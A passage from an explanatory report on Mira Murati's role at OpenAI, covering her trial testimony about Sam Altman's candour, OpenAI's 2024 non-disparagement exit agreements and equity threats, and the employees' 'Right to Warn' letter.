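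If her account is right, Murati acted as a CTO should when she doubted a convenient exemption, checked it and got the model reviewed. The account is her own and flatters her, but she gave it under oath, and Kwon was in a position to contradict it. It is less reassuring about the board, which is a fragile safeguard if it works only when an executive refuses to take the chief executive's word.

The episode is also weak evidence about May 2024, because an executive can insist on every required review and still leave the reviewers too little time. In 2023 the danger was that a model would skip its review altogether. GPT-4o did get a safety assessment, and the complaint was that nine days was too short for it.

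### Murati's word on Altman

Murati also complained more broadly about Altman, testifying that he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). She objected to his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he set executives against one another and undermined her as CTO. When a lawyer asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always". Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and Peters reported that she described her criticism as entirely about management.

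The complaint that Murati was undermined affects how much responsibility she bears. Brockman officially reported to her, but according to the Wall Street Journal article, he went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she objected to how Altman was managing the company, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, Murati had less control over research, product and safety than her job description implied. Much of this account again seems to come from Murati, so it deserves some caution.

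Murati spoke very differently about Altman while she still worked for him. In March 2024, after denying the New York Times report that she had complained to the board about him, she told staff that individual directors had contacted her. She said she had given them feedback that she had already given Altman directly, and that she and Altman "had a strong and productive partnership".

This does not directly contradict her testimony, because people can work productively with a boss they do not fully trust. But employees who heard it would probably not have guessed that she believed Altman had misled her about a safety review, or that she had supplied most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo.

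Murati's testimony is a better guide to what she thought than what she said in 2024, when she had an obvious reason to sound loyal. By 2026 she had some reason to be hostile, since she was running a competitor and, as The Next Web reported, two of its cofounders and another founding team member had returned to OpenAI that January. But her testimony closely matches the first page of Sutskever's memo, which accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and pitting them against each other. Sutskever wrote the memo well before Murati had her own company.

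When Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman on 12 May, they used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In June, Emily Chang asked Murati whether she still trusted Altman. Murati avoided the question and returned to her argument for checks and balances. She said that OpenAI would have "imploded" in November 2023 without her, and that she should have pushed harder at the time for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency.

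## The non-disparagement agreements

Most of the people who described Murati's private decisions to journalists would not give their names. One likely reason is the contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It banned them from criticising the company for life, and those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. Piper (2024) revealed the contract in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation.

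### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, in the form of units in a holding company. The units vested gradually, and employees tended to think of vested units as theirs, like salary already paid. The agreements granting the units required departing employees to sign a release.

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee began with a letter confirming the resignation and telling the employee to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" in order to keep any vested units. As most people would expect from that phrase, the release included a promise not to sue over things like unpaid wages or discrimination. But it also forbade "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if made in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This ban had no end date and no exception for true criticism. It also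 protected the company's officers and employees, so a researcher who signed could not freely criticise Murati either.

A separate paragraph required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could discuss them with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family, but was liable if any of those people disclosed them. In exchange, OpenAI offered only the equity the employee had already earned. If the company could show a breach, it was entitled to take the equity back and claim damages and legal costs.

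The release became void after seven days, which seems inconsistent with the 60 days in the letter. An employee who missed the first deadline would have needed OpenAI to issue a new release before the 60 days ran out. On 22 May, Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which quoted OpenAI's emails to people who had asked for more time. A company representative told one of them that the release "requires your signature within 7 days", and OpenAI warned another that not signing could affect their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

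One former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, saying that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and depended on these occasional sales, which the company organised. An employee shut out of them would still own the units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had cancelled nothing, but the units might be worthless in practice for years.

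### Why silence mattered for safety

OpenAI had made safety commitments that outsiders could not check, such as the 20% pledge. Its researchers were best placed to say whether it was keeping them, but under these terms they could lose most of their pay if they did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, said publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum by leaving without signing.

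The secrecy clause made the problem worse, because outsiders could assume that former staff who stayed silent had no serious complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from about the end of May, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Its list of possible signatories included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The post did not establish that either had signed, and invited people who were free of the terms to say so. One commenter replied that such officials already have good reason not to attack individual companies in public, and that several of their jobs require them to give up their shares. That is fair, but the public cannot take a restriction on an official into account without knowing it exists.

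The clause's effect on what people said is less clear. Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, both spoke out that month, and neither was bound by the agreement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Krueger shared Leike's concerns and added her own about accountability, transparency and how the company made decisions. Two people are a small sample, however. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote under the LessWrong post that they had signed but the risk of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

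This former employee thought other pressures mattered more: confidentiality agreements covered anything staff had observed inside a laboratory, laboratories could make life difficult for a critic's colleagues, and researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts. If this is right, removing the ban on disparagement would free former staff to state their opinions but not to publish much of the evidence for them. A researcher could say that OpenAI neglected safety, but might still be forbidden to say how many chips the safety team had. That may be one reason Leike's posts contained no figures.

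OpenAI's exit documents allowed former employees to give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations. This protected someone with a discrimination complaint, but it was much less useful to a researcher who thought OpenAI was giving its superalignment team too little compute, because breaking a voluntary pledge about research is not obviously illegal.

### Who signed the documents

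When Piper's first story appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. She asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day, Altman admitted on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

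Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. By his account, then, OpenAI had known about the problem since roughly April, but it made no public correction until a journalist exposed it.

The documents in Vox's second story made the executives' professed ignorance harder to believe:

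| Document | What it did | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers for the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Let the company cancel vested equity or exclude holders from sales | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Letter confirming a resignation, 2024 | Made keeping vested units conditional on signing a release | Jason Kwon, then named as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
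| General release, 2024 | Banned disparagement and disclosure of the terms | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers without reading every page. But these documents set out who controlled his employees' main form of pay, and his were the only signatures on the page. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the short letter he signed stated the threat to equity in one plain sentence.

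Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, went much further in a 2025 declaration for Musk's lawsuit, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). According to Futurism, Altman had denied all knowledge of the clause at a staff meeting just before Vox published the documents. Markov is a useful witness to what Altman told staff, but his belief that Altman was lying seems to rest largely on the same signatures. He worked for a competitor, though he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge rejected the brief containing his declaration because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

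Neither the exit papers nor Vox's two stories name Murati as having signed, drafted or approved the terms, and Markov's declaration, as reported, accuses only Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) gives a small indication of which executives handled the matter. According to one unnamed person, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took the questions about the contracts at the weekly staff meeting on 22 May, while Murati discussed the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers.

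This suggests that the contracts were not Murati's responsibility, but it does not show what she knew about them. The safety researchers who received these papers had worked in her organisation. If she held units herself, her own grant agreement probably required a release too. But the phrase "release of claims" did not indicate a lifelong ban on criticism, and the people who had seen the full text were forbidden to discuss it with former colleagues. She could have worked there for years without reading the full text. After that week's meeting, however, she almost certainly knew the terms.

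### OpenAI's reversal and the open letter

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to say that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from them. It did not release people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from disparaging them. These people probably had enough standing to negotiate, and some of them may have had the most to tell.

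The reversal was a large improvement but did not resolve everything. The email released one former employee from the ban on disparagement but not from the ban on admitting that it had existed. He asked for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed. Vox pointed out that the company had not promised to let critics and people who refused to sign take part in tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

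Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for much more in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that until governments can supervise these companies effectively, their employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

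Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, which suggests they did not feel safe two weeks after the reversal. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo was blunter in a New York Times interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI.

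The signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks and using vested pay to punish it. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a culture in which staff could also speak to the public while protecting trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Hilton and colleagues accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go straight to the public until then.

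This last request could harm the companies, because an employee may be wrong about a risk or may publish details that help a competitor or a criminal, and nobody can make those details secret again. But if the companies refused it, they could answer every complaint about their safety work by citing their confidentiality agreements. The proposed order, with internal and official channels first and publication as a last resort, is a reasonable compromise if the channels are independent.

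### Murati's answer

Swisher asked Murati about the letter six days after it was published. Swisher said she would not go into vested equity, because she thought OpenAI had apologised and corrected that, but asked whether employees should be able to voice their concerns. "Definitely", Murati replied, according to the On With Kara Swisher transcript. She said the company thought debate was "super important", including the ability to raise safety concerns publicly.

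As an example, Murati said that OpenAI had been open about its worries over misinformation since GPT-2, an early language model. This example was weaker than her principle, because the letter was about whether staff could warn the public about the company, not whether the company warned the public about its technology. She then said that rapid progress had made people anxious about whether society was ready, and that this anxiety was understandable. But the signatories had complained about confidentiality agreements and retaliation, which better preparation by society would not fix.

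Taken at face value, Murati committed OpenAI to letting people criticise it publicly over safety when she answered "definitely". The company had already conceded most of that in writing on 23 May. She did not offer an anonymous channel or say whether an employee could reveal confidential information if OpenAI ignored a warning. She also did not promise that critics would keep their jobs or their access to tender offers. Her interview answer would not have overridden a signed contract, although an employee in trouble for speaking out could have quoted it to her.

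Swisher was right that OpenAI had dropped the threat to equity, but she set the subject aside without asking Murati when she had learned of the threat. Murati never explained why OpenAI's secrecy terms had been stricter than other companies'. The wider dispute continued after Murati left the company. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed for what it called a "breach of trust" said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
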